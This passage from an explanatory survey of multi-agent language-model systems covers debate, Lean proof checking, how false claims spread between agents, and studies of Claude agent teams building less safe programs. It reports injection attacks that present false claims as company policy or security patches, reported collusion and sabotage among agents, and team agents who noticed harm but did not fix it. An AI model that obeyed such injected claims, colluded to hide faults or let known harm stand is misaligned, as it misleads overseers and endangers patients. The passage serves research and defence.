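Switching reasoning off made discussion more useful. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that reasoning halves conformity, because the two experiments measure different things. Reasoning models withheld dissent less often, but when they repeated the majority's answer, they usually gave it in private as well. Some may have found the majority persuasive, which the measure can't distinguish from giving in. Reasoning models also tended to share only clues that supported their own answers, so the decisive clue often never reached the group. The agents exchanged recommendations and single clues rather than arguments, so a free discussion might go better.

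Debate may also work best where the first answer is unreliable, as the inequality at the start of this section implies. In *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), agents classified how the parts of an argument relate to each other. Debating every case improved 249 answers and worsened 236. Where the first agent was least confident, debate improved 54 answers and worsened 41. Where it was most confident, debate changed 49 answers, 62% of them for the worse. The last two results are consistent with the inequality, but both differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

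A designer can't supply the missing judgment by telling agents to disagree. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees debate opinion questions, including some committees made up of GPT-5.6 models. Agents strongly agreed with each other in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. But in at least 92% of comparisons, an agent chose the same option at the end of the debate as at the start. These questions have no right answers, so keeping the same choice was not necessarily a mistake. But because much of the disagreement came from the instructions, a critic's hostility is poor evidence that the work is bad.

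### A checker that almost never approves bad work

Approval is much more reliable when software can check the whole job. Suppose only one draft in 100 is good. A draft the usual reviewer approves is still bad 97% of the time. If a program approves every good draft and only one in a million bad drafts, a draft it approves is bad about 0.01% of the time. Extra reviewers and votes then add almost nothing, and more parallel attempts can only help, apart from their cost.

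Lean, which checks mathematical proofs by computer, comes close to being a perfectly reliable reviewer. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Their first attempts failed, even though the checker was just as reliable, because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) describes as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Agents could look up which statements still needed proof and work on them at the same time.

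In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) describes a second run with 1,000 agents, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. One lead divided the work among 999 helpers, who claimed tasks and shared notes in an ordinary database. They finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first team, and produced a proof a seventh as long. This doesn't show that 1,000 agents are better than dozens, because the second team also had a newer model, a list of 59 intermediate milestones, and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved.

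It does show how a mechanical check changes the manager's job. The lead had to divide the problem sensibly but never had to judge whether a helper's proof was correct, because a grader checked each proof submitted to the shared repository. The parts of a proof also fit together more easily than the parts of most software. Once two agents agree on the exact statement of a lemma, one can rely on it while the other proves it, and any valid proof will do. In Cognition's example, the agents that made the mismatched bird and pipes had no such agreed statement to work from.

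Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports a still larger project, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work turned up 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, besides many misprints and similar slips. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report finding an issue in a published argument for the theorem and taking another route. Expert human reviewers had missed these faults, so the work improved on human checking even in a field known for its rigour.

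### What a proof checker cannot check

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. The mathematician John Baez gives the example of problem 480, one of Paul Erdős's open problems. An AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof, but only because somebody had translated the problem into formal language incorrectly. More parallel attempts make such false successes more likely, because a mistaken statement may be much easier to prove than the intended one, and only one agent has to find the easy proof.

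For Fermat's theorem, a program confirmed that Anthropic's formal statement matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main public library. The classification is harder to check by eye because its statement relies on defining sixteen infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, as well as the simpler cyclic and alternating groups. In the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2024), one contributor expected the exceptional groups to be easy to define but much harder to prove anything about. If so, people can concentrate on the definitions, which are the easier part.

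A proof can also assume too much, because Lean lets authors add axioms. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Jason Rute warns that each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. The published proof of Fermat's theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

Finally, the checker is software and can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that let users derive a contradiction, and from that "prove" any statement. Lean's developers fixed the main fault within about three hours of the report and the rest within five days. The false proof also relied on an extra axiom, which appeared in Lean's list of the proof's assumptions. So $p_B$ is slightly above zero, and anyone using thousands of agents to search for proofs should check that list every time.

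How much people have to read depends on their purpose. Someone who only wants to know that Fermat's theorem is true can read just the final statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms. The 29,500 intermediate theorems could be oddly worded without making the conclusion less certain. But if the aim is to verify the existing literature, each translated statement has to match its source, and Lean can't check that. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, a Chinese news report on FormaTheoria, names this as one of the project's main difficulties. The project's agents review the translations separately from the proofs, and the system stops and refers doubtful cases to a person.

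## Where errors spread and where failures concentrate

A proof checker applies the same test to every piece of work. An orchestrator is usually a language model, so it may catch a worker's mistake or pass it on, and it also makes its own mistakes. Researchers disagree about whether a central agent, or hub, limits errors or spreads them. A hub sees every worker's results and can drop a bad one before it reaches the final product, but it may also be a single point of failure because its mistakes reach every worker. Kim and colleagues' error amplification figures can't resolve this disagreement because they don't separate errors that begin with a worker from those that begin with the hub.

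### Faulty workers and faulty managers

The best-known early result is that hierarchical systems withstand a faulty agent better than flat or linear ones. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent in a team unreliable. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it introduced subtle errors or edited its messages, by default corrupting a fifth of the lines or sentences. Performance fell by an average of 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat ones and 23.7% in linear ones, where each agent passes its work to the next.

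In both hierarchical systems, the faulty agent was a worker and a judge or critic produced the final answer, so the result shows only that a hub can filter out a worker's errors. In a smaller test in the same paper, programming scores were lower when the fault was in the agent that hands out tasks than when it was in the agent that carries them out (25.3 against 29.3 in one framework, and 22.0 against 26.8 in the other). Huang and colleagues suggest that an agent whose role is to follow instructions struggles to recognize a bad instruction. Those two frameworks were flat and linear, so the paper does not test a faulty judge in a hierarchy.

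The hierarchies' advantage may come more from checking than from their shape. In one programming team that worked in a linear sequence, a faulty coder cut the success rate from 76.2% to 43.3%. Telling the agents to challenge each other's work and adding an inspector to correct their messages brought the rate back to 75.0% without changing the order of work. The tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, with only two frameworks for each type of structure, so the exact ranking of structures may not hold for current systems.

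### A model of how a claim spreads

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared how false claims spread from a hub and from a worker in two frameworks with a star structure, where workers communicate only through the hub. When a false claim started at the hub, every agent adopted it. When it started at a worker, an average of 15.9% of agents adopted it in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. Each system had four agents, so these averages suggest that the claim rarely spread beyond the worker where it began.

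To describe the spread, Xie and colleagues borrow equations from the study of epidemics. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ has adopted the claim by round $t$, and let $N(i)$ be the agents whose messages it reads. Then

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j\in N(i)}\bigl(1-\beta\, s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The infection rate $\beta$ is the chance that an agent adopts the claim after reading a message from one agent that holds it. The recovery rate $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round, whether by correcting itself, checking a source or forgetting. The product is the probability that none of the messages an agent reads persuades it. If $\beta$ is 0.37 and an agent reads messages from two others that hold the claim, it adopts the claim with probability $1-0.63^2$, or about 60%.

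Xie and colleagues fitted the two rates to experiments with five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each structure.

| Structure | Infection rate | Recovery rate | Agents reached by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star (centralized) | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some two-way links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Fully connected (decentralized) | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

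### What the fitted rates mean

An error is nearly twice as likely to cross a given link in the centralized system (0.67 per round) as in the fully connected one (0.37), but a worker in the centralized system reads only one other agent, while each agent in the fully connected system reads four. If all the others already hold the claim, the worker adopts it in the next round with probability 67%, and the fully connected agent with probability $1-0.63^4$, or 84%. The extra links make up for the lower rate, which is why the claim reached nearly everyone in both systems.

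The rates also depend on what is spreading. These trials used a random codeword and counted an agent as infected if it repeated the codeword exactly. A meaningless codeword gives an agent nothing to correct, so recovery rates near zero are unsurprising. The large gap between centralized and decentralized systems disappeared when Xie and colleagues fitted the model to logs of realistic attacks instead. The two star frameworks then had infection rates of 0.22 and 0.47, and the two fully connected ones had 0.27 and 0.36.

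A more serious problem is that the model uses the same infection rate for messages into and out of the hub. With the star's fitted rates, the model predicts that a claim starting at one worker will reach about 98% of five agents within five rounds, but in the test that compared hubs with workers, it reached 10% to 16%. This comparison is loose because the two tests used different claims and frameworks, but a model with a single rate cannot represent a hub that filters incoming messages. Fitting the curves could not reveal the problem because it starts every agent at the same average level of infection, regardless of where the codeword began.

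Xie and colleagues also derive a test for early growth, which predicts that a claim will spread if $\beta\rho(A) > \delta$. Here $A$ is the matrix of which agents read which, and $\rho(A)$ is the size of its largest eigenvalue, which is 2 for the five-agent star and 4 for the fully connected system. For a one-way chain it is 0, because no message returns to an earlier agent. The test therefore predicts that a claim will die out in a chain, but the codeword reached 92% of the agents there because each agent only had to pass it on once. Xie and colleagues describe the test as a heuristic for early analysis and don't recommend it as a calibrated predictor of risk.

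### From repeated claims to wrong results

A claim can reach every agent without affecting the final result, so measures of spread and of effect on the result can differ widely. In one test, Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. All the agents adopted it in five of six frameworks, and 89% did in the sixth, even though some of the systems included reviewers. A reviewer needs newer information to reject an outdated notice.

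Another test inserted a false claim as an ordinary message and checked whether it affected the final output. It rarely did, although in one setting it succeeded 46.7% of the time. When the message presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security patch, it succeeded 77% to 100% of the time in five of the six frameworks and 32% to 52% of the time in the sixth, CrewAI. CrewAI and LangGraph are both stars, with messages passing through a central hub, yet the same attacks nearly always succeeded in LangGraph. How the hub handles messages therefore matters a great deal, even between systems with the same layout.

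Xie and colleagues propose a filter that intercepts messages between agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. It passes on claims that the record supports and returns claims that contradict it to the sender for correction. The filter has three modes for handling the remaining claims, which are uncertain. The least strict mode passes them on with a warning label, the middle mode checks only those from hubs, and the strictest checks them all. The next table gives averages over three frameworks and three kinds of attack.

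| Defence | Results free of the false claim | Results also usable | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Filter, cheapest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Filter, middle mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Filter, strictest mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

Checking only the hubs' uncertain claims gave nearly the same protection as checking every agent's and used about half the tokens. Two existing guardrails kept the false claim out of 76% and 79% of results, but mostly by preventing the work from finishing, and at most 16% of runs were both safe and usable. The filter's ability to block claims was essential, since a version that could detect false claims but not stop them protected 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% without any defence.

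Some results were weaker than the averages. For example, the mode with the lowest overhead protected only 58% of LangGraph runs when the false claim was presented as company policy. The checks also used a knowledge base that Xie and colleagues had built themselves, so some of the stricter modes' benefit may come from supplying evidence that the agents lacked, as Ao and colleagues' theorem would suggest. A company without a reliable source to check against would probably benefit less.

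### Why a diagram is not enough

*ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) studied the spread of opinions rather than factual claims. Its agents answered questions about 56 human values, such as tradition and equality, and a language model scored how strongly each answer endorsed the value. The researchers then added biased answers to what one agent read and measured how far the system's final answers moved.

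A single agent's response was roughly linear. When the average score of the answers it read rose by one point, the score of its own answer rose by $b$ points, where $b$ averaged from 0.32 to 0.61 depending on the model. The differences in $b$ between values were even larger. If each layer of agents passes on a fraction $b$ of the change, then after three layers 94% remains when $b$ is 0.98, 21% when $b$ is 0.59 and 2% when $b$ is 0.28. In the layered systems that Liu and colleagues tested, biases with a high $b$ persisted, while those with a low $b$ soon faded.

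A bias had more effect when it started at a central agent or one whose messages could reach more of the final outputs. It had less effect when that agent also read many unbiased answers, which diluted the bias. These effects oppose each other in a hub, which is central and reads many answers.

Liu and colleagues tried to predict the effect of an agent's bias by multiplying $b$ by the share of final outputs the agent could reach, then dividing by one plus the number of agents it read. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.67 in meshes, where agents are linked to one another without a hub, and at 0.52 in chains, but at −0.23 in stars. Dividing by the number of inputs treats a hub as if it averaged everything it read, which makes its predicted influence small. Real hubs may ignore most of their messages or give one of them decisive weight, and the diagram does not show which.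 Liu and colleagues also attribute the failure to the way a central agent combines its inputs.

They also tested a writing pipeline in which a planner wrote an outline, a drafter turned it into an article and a reviser polished it. Only the planner was instructed to favor a particular value. On a scale from 1 to 7, its outlines scored 7.0 for endorsing the value and the finished articles scored 6.9 or 7.0, compared with 3.0 or 4.0 without the instruction. The reviser was told not to add claims, and no agent was told to question the outline, so the test doesn't show whether a critic would have reduced the bias.

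### Following one error through a chain

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measure how each agent responds to errors instead of assuming that all agents respond alike. Their method, REPA, runs a system twice on the same question, once normally and once with an error inserted, and keeps everything else the same. A language model scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output differ between the runs. It gives separate scores for four kinds of error, including factual mistakes and hallucinations.

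From many such pairs, Yu and colleagues estimate two maps for each agent $v$:

$$x_v^{\text{in}} = A_v f_v, \qquad x_v^{\text{out}} = M_v x_v^{\text{in}}.$$

Here $f_v$ lists the changes in everything the agent reads, $A_v$ describes how those changes alter its input as a whole, and $M_v$ describes how a change in the input alters its output. With four kinds of error, $M_v$ is a four-by-four table, because one kind in the input can turn into another in the output. REPA predicts the effect on the final answer by multiplying the maps along each path from the error to the last agent and adding the products.

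In a small example with one kind of error, a researcher reads some documents and sends notes to an analyst, who sends an analysis to a writer. Each agent passes on 80% of any change in its input. The analyst's input is half notes and half documents, and the writer's is half analysis and half documents. An error of size 1 appears either in only the researcher's copy of the documents or in everyone's copy.

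| Size of the change | Error in the researcher's copy only | Error in everyone's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's output | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Analyst's input | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Analyst's output | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Writer's input | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Writer's output | 0.13 | 0.69 |

The same error does more than five times as much damage when all three agents read it as when only the researcher does, because it enters again at every step. If only the researcher reads it, halving any one agent's responsiveness to errors halves the damage. If all three read it, the writer is the best place to intervene. Halving the writer's responsiveness still halves the damage, while halving the analyst's reduces it by 21% and halving the researcher's by only 9%.

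Measurements of real models show the same contrast. Yu and colleagues tested three Qwen models in six kinds of workflow on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. An error in the shared input lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while an error in one agent's input lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. Other agents can often compensate for one misinformed agent, but they are much less likely to do so when they have all read the same error. In the mesh workflow, one model's accuracy fell from 38% to 8%.

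### How well the measurements predict

REPA ranked conditions well by how much an inserted error would change the final answer. Its rank correlation with the measured changes averaged 0.84 across the three models, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression from the error to the final answer. In a wider test on ten question sets, REPA's correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

The comparison with direct regression favors REPA, because REPA took into account where the error entered, while the regression used one formula for every location. As the example shows, location makes a large difference, so a regression with separate formulas for shared and local errors would be a fairer comparison. REPA was also only slightly better at predicting the size of each change, with an average error of 0.23 against 0.25. It predicts how much the content of an answer will change, not whether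 the answer will be wrong.

Yu and colleagues also used REPA to decide which agent should receive extra evidence. Giving retrieved documents to that one agent raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over giving none, for 16% more tokens. This worked better and used fewer tokens than giving them to the agents at the start of the workflow. Giving them to every agent used far more tokens and did about as well overall, with a clear advantage for only one of the three models. Most of the 19 points probably come from having the documents at all. Yu and colleagues did not test always giving them to the last agent, a simple rule that would have worked well in the example above.

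A separate repair test did include that rule. The researchers disabled some agents, which lowered accuracy from 32% to 17%, and let each method restore one. Restoring the agent that REPA chose raised accuracy to 31% and did better than always restoring the last agent. To choose, REPA needed a record of the system answering the same question without the fault, which a developer investigating a real failure may not have.

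### When a hub helps and when it hurts

Hubs tend to help when workers make separate mistakes. In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Parks and Alharthi (2026) had a small Qwen model update a record over 12 steps of arithmetic. With four workers proposing each update and a judge settling it, the total error was 1,184, compared with 2,094 for a chain of single agents. But when the researchers changed a number in the input by 15, the judged system's final answer changed by 444, compared with 238 for the chain. Comparing four proposals can cancel the workers' separate mistakes, but it cannot correct an error in the input they all share.

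The second result is hard to interpret, however, because changing the input also changes the correct answer. Even a system that followed the rules perfectly would change its output, so some of what Parks and Alharthi treat as fragility could be correct calculation. The judged system also used about five model calls per step, compared with one for the chain. The gain doesn't seem to require a judge, since total error was 1,241 in a fully connected system where workers revised their proposals after seeing each other's and then voted.

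Hubs do less well when the fault is in the messages. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) injected communication faults into several kinds of system. Switching to a flat structure rescued 19% to 27% of failed cases, while switching to another model rescued at most 4.5%. Some cases would have succeeded on a second try anyway, but that is true for both kinds of switch, so the structure must have made a real difference. Agents recovered as long as they had some unaffected route to the information they needed.

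This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that hierarchies did better than flat teams, because the two results involve different failures. Someone has to reject a worker's bad code, whereas a lost or garbled message requires another way to get the information. A hub with sole access to the user's request can reject bad code, but it leaves workers with no other source for that information. If workers can also read the original request, they can recover from a garbled instruction and may notice when the hub has misunderstood the task.

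### Why most failures can come from the hub

In runs without injected errors, hubs seem to cause a large share of failures. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026), annotators examined failed runs from four systems with GPT-4o as the orchestrator. They blamed the orchestrator's planning or its choice of worker for most failures in every system, and for 79.0% in the worst one.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs from the first error to the first visible symptom, which were typically five recorded steps apart. In one system, CaptainAgent, 20% of the failures began when the manager gave the group the wrong task. In another, Magentic-One, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error. The agents never used this evidence, but a reviewer looking for contradictions could have found it.

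A high share of failures does not show that a system would be better off without its hub. Adding the orchestrator's own mistakes to Banu's formula shows why. As before, each of $n$ workers errs with probability $p$, and the orchestrator catches each error with probability $d$. If the orchestrator also ruins the task with probability $h$, and all these errors are independent, the task fails with probability

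$$1-(1-h)\bigl(1-p(1-d)\bigr)^n.$$

The table takes three workers that each err 10% of the time and an orchestrator that errs 5% of the time.

| Workers' errors caught | Tasks that fail | Failures in which the orchestrator erred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 16% |
| Half | 19% | 27% |
| Nine in ten | 8% | 64% |

The orchestrator's own error rate is the same in every row. Its errors account for a larger share of the failures only because fewer of the workers' errors get through. An annotator who saw only the failed runs would put the most blame on the orchestrator in the last row, even though that system fails least often.

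The share does help in deciding what to fix next. If an orchestrator catches half of its workers' errors, halving the errors it misses lowers the failure rate from 19% to 12%, while halving its own errors lowers it only to 16%. Once it catches nine in ten, halving its own errors helps more, lowering the failure rate to 5.4% rather than 6.4%. At that point, adding a reviewer who reads the orchestrator's plan before the workers start helps more than adding another reviewer for the workers' results.

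## Can overseers see misconduct, and is anyone responsible for stopping it?

The calculations so far assume that at least one reviewer can see each fault and that reviewers report the faults they see. But a harm may appear only in a part of the system that nobody is checking, or a reviewer may gain something by keeping quiet. The person in charge gets a clean report in both cases, but the remedies are different.

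### A supervisor who keeps quiet

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole published a model of a three-level organization. A worker (economists say "agent") does the job, a supervisor observes how well it goes, and a principal at the top relies on the supervisor's report. The working-paper version, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), gives the example of a worker who makes parts, some of them faulty. The principal can't tell which, but the supervisor tests a sample.

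Suppose the principal fines the worker \$10 for each faulty part that the supervisor reports. If nobody can bribe the supervisor, the principal can get a full and honest report for a fixed wage, because the supervisor gains nothing by lying.

Secret payments change this. If the sample contains four faulty parts, an honest report costs the worker \$40, so both gain if the worker pays the supervisor \$20 to report none. Paying the supervisor a \$10 bounty for each reported fault doesn't solve the problem. Hiding a fault would then cost the supervisor as much as it saves the worker, but the two can agree in advance that the supervisor will pass the bounties to the worker. The bounties then cancel out the worker's fines, so the fines no longer encourage careful work. In Tirole's example, the principal does better without a supervisor.

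That result is extreme because the principal has no other way to learn about quality. If customers later return the faulty parts, the principal can tie the supervisor's pay to the number of returns. Tirole also expects most hidden payments to take a form other than money. As evidence that supervisors protect their workers, the paper cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, whose studies of a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly found that foremen mostly sided with their employees.

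A worker might also pay the supervisor not to look in the first place. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model and shows that the principal can ignore it if monitoring is likely to produce information at low cost.

Language model agents do not earn wages, so the model applies to them only by analogy. A reviewing agent would need some other reason to favor the worker over the client. Training might give it one by rewarding both agents whenever a task ended in approval. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion and sabotage in experiments on groups of Claude agents, so intentional misconduct is a real possibility. But a team can also do harm without intentional misconduct, and most of the evidence below is about agents that were not hiding anything.

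### Who could have prevented it?

When nobody has concealed anything, it can still be hard to say who should have stopped a harm. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, give a precise definition for decisions that people make in turn. They picture the procedure as a tree. Each branching point belongs to the member who moves there, and each end point has an outcome. Let $\text{win}_a(S)$ be the set of points from which member $a$ can guarantee an outcome in the set $S$, whatever the others do. Member $a$ is responsible for the outcome $\ell(n)$ at end point $n$ if

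$$\text{path}(n)\,\cap\,\text{win}_a\bigl(\text{all outcomes except } \ell(n)\bigr)\neq\varnothing.$$

Member $a$ is responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the path to it, $a$ could have guaranteed a different one. Responsibility is diffused if two or more members are responsible for the same outcome.

For example, suppose the US Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The President could have made the bill law by signing it, and Congress could have done so by overriding the veto, so both are responsible for its failure. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) has a simpler case, in which the fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it. If both do, either factory could have saved the fish by not polluting.

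Two reviewers in series are in the same position as the factories. If both approve a forged invoice, both are responsible, because either could have blocked it. But if the first reviewer rejects a genuine invoice, nobody is responsible under the definition, because that reviewer could not have guaranteed its acceptance. In a polyarchy, nobody is responsible when the first reviewer approves a forged invoice, because the second might have approved it anyway. Most people would blame the first reviewer in the last two cases, so this definition of responsibility is narrower than the everyday one.

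Naumov and Tao prove that any procedure without diffusion of responsibility is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that on every path the decision eventually reaches one member who can choose any outcome alone. With only two members, one of them must be a dictator from the start. To see why, suppose that one member could reject a proposal outright but passes it on, and the next member approves it when they could still have rejected it. Both could have prevented the approval, so responsibility is diffused. Avoiding such cases requires leaving the whole choice to one member.

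The converse does not hold. Giving one agent the last word doesn't remove diffusion of responsibility as long as others can also settle the outcome. In the example, Congress is a dictator because it can reject any bill and override any veto, yet it shares responsibility with the President when a vetoed bill dies.

The theorem also assumes that members move one at a time and see every earlier move. A majority vote by secret ballot among three members does not meet this assumption. It is free of diffusion, but only because nobody is responsible for the result, since no single voter can guarantee any outcome.

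### One manager and eight coders

Srinivasan and colleagues use "diffusion of responsibility" for something they can observe: agents that would prevent a harm when working alone fail to prevent it in a team. This is closer to the use in psychology, where John Darley and Bibb Latané studied bystanders in emergencies in 1968. Naumov and Tao's theorem does not predict it, because an agent may have the power to stop a harm and never use it. (The "bystander effect" that Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, describe is different again. It concerns agents that reason less independently under simulated social pressure.)

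Shen and colleagues found that teams of Claude agents were often less aligned than single agents. To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues reused the sepsis and news tasks with five Claude models. In the basic team, a manager splits the job into eight modules and assigns each to a different coder. The coders share a workspace but can't message each other, and the manager can read files but not edit them. All nine agents run on the same model. For comparison, a single coder builds the whole program. The researchers ran each combination of model and arrangement about 30 times.

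The safety score for sepsis is the share of septic test patients that the finished program treats. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's average score was 59 percentage points below the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. For news, the safety score is the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. More capable models did worse on one task but not on the other, so a developer can't predict a team's behavior from the model's capability or from results on a different task.

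The size of the gap is also a poor measure of how safe the program is. Remedies raised the Mythos Preview team's sepsis score by 84 points, so without them the score can't have averaged more than 16%, which is no better than treating 16 patients in 100 at random. Remedies raised the Sonnet 4.6 team's score by 19 points, so both the team and the single agent originally missed at least 18% of septic patients, despite the tiny gap between them.

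### Which remedies closed the gap

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several changes to the basic team:

- In a group chat, all nine agents could post and read messages, and the manager opened with a summary of who was doing what.
- Under review, a coder could not finish a module until a reviewer approved it. The reviewers were eight extra agents, the other coders or the manager.
- Safety review used the same three sets of reviewers, but told them to test whether each submission kept the whole system safe.
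- Shared responsibility made every coder personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Central responsibility required coders to report concerns to the manager, who decided what to do.
- A safety lead was one of the eight coders, with responsibility for the safety of the finished program and permission to change any file.
- A safety document was a specification for the whole system that the manager wrote before dividing the work, and that every coder received.

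Some of these changes mention safety, which the basic team's instructions do not stress, so the comparison could have been unfair. The researchers therefore also ran a single agent with two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety. They counted a remedy as successful if the team's score fell within the range of the two single agents.

No form of review reliably closed the gap on either task, and neither did shared or central responsibility. Group chat closed most of the sepsis gap with Mythos Preview, nearly half of it with Opus 4.7, and none of it with Opus 4.6. Combining the safety lead with the document worked best. The next table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each team's average safety score and the ordinary single agent's.

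| Model | Sepsis, basic team | Sepsis, with lead | Sepsis, with lead and document | News, basic team | News, with lead | News, with lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | +19 | +25 | −3 | +2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −13 | −7 | −17 | −10 | −1 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | +3 | +1 | −12 | −5 | −8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | +15 | +18 | −14 | −14 | −2 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −5 | +6 | −15 | −20 | −4 |

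The evidence for using a lead without a document comes mostly from the sepsis task. Averaged over the models, a lead raised the sepsis score by 26 points but the news score by only 1.5, which could easily be chance, and with Opus 4.1 the news score fell. The combination did better than the basic team for every model on both tasks, and on sepsis it improved the worst runs as well as the average. The worst runs matter because a rare, very unsafe program may do more damage than a slightly lower average.

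A program can earn a perfect sepsis score by treating everyone, so a higher safety score does not always mean a better program. Some of the lead's effect is probably extra caution rather than better diagnosis. A hospital may want that caution, but a team that scores 25 points above the single agent has overshot the researchers' target behaviour.

The same remedies carried over to the consulting tasks, where the researchers appointed an ethics lead who had authority over the team and sat outside its chain of delegation. With Opus 4.1, the ethics lead alone raised the proposals' ethics scores above the single agent's, and adding the document raised them further. Opus 4.7 teams also scored lower than the single agent in some conditions, while the other models showed smaller gaps. Some of those gaps may be understated because the analysis excluded runs that produced no proposal, which removed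 124 of 150 single-agent runs for one model. If many of those were refusals, the average excludes the single agent's most ethical behaviour.

The researchers tested only Claude models and call for tests on others. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, whose fellowship program also supported the research.

### Testing, finding and fixing

A team could produce an unsafe program because nobody runs it, because nobody who runs it notices the harm, or because whoever notices does nothing. To distinguish these cases, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the assembled program on real data, seen it harm patients, and tried to fix it. Claude also recorded whether agents passed the problem to someone else or argued that it needed no fixing, and had to support every positive finding with a verbatim quotation.

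On sepsis, Mythos Preview teams tested the program less often than the single agent did, found harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they found. Each team had nine agents that could have run the program, but each agent had its own module to finish and none was responsible for running the whole program.

The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap these behaviours explain. They started with the single agent's average advantage over the team, after accounting for differences between models. They then compared runs that matched on whether anyone had tested the program, then also on whether anyone had found harm, and finally also on whether anyone had tried to fix it. If these behaviours explain the gap, it should shrink at each step.

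| Behaviours taken into account | Single agent's advantage, sepsis | Single agent's advantage, news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1 points | 12.4 points |
| Testing | 18.4 | 11.3 |
| Testing and finding | 16.8 | 11.3 |
| Testing, finding and fixing | 3.9 | 10.4 |

On sepsis, the advantage falls by 20.2 of its 24.1 points (84%), and the remainder is not statistically significant. The 95% interval for this fall is 11 to 30 points, so the share could be much lower than 84%. Most of the fall comes at the last step. Runs in which an agent found harm but nobody tried to fix it did especially badly. This makes sense because a program has to be fairly bad before anyone can see it failing.

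This does not prove that more testing and fixing would close 84% of the gap. As the researchers point out, they assigned runs to arrangements at random but did not assign the behaviours. A cautious agent may both test more and write a safer program to begin with. "Trying to fix" is also very close to the outcome, since it includes rewriting the program after seeing that it missed septic patients. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which might have influenced its labels despite the rule about quotations.

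The results for the remedies support this explanation. The same three behaviours account for 76% of the safety lead's benefit on sepsis but only 6% of the document's. We would expect this if a lead makes someone check the program, while a document makes each coder more careful from the start. That difference would also explain why the two work well together.

On news, the behaviours explain only 16% of the gap, a share that is not quite statistically significant ($p = 0.055$). Agents in the basic teams noticed harm in 7% of news runs on average, and never with Mythos Preview, compared with 27% of sepsis runs. The researchers argue that the small share is not due to a lack of data, because the estimates are precise. Opus 4.7 was the only model for which testing, finding and fixing consistently explained part of the gap, and they explained only 21% of it. The claim in the paper's summary that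 diffusion of responsibility "substantially accounts" for the safety gap is fair for sepsis but too strong for news.

Something else must cause most of the news gap. The goal of limiting misinformation may never reach some of the coders, as happened in the transcripts Shen and colleagues described. The document raised news scores by 5 points without increasing testing, which fits this explanation, but that is less than half of the 12-point gap.

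### Why checking the parts can miss the harm

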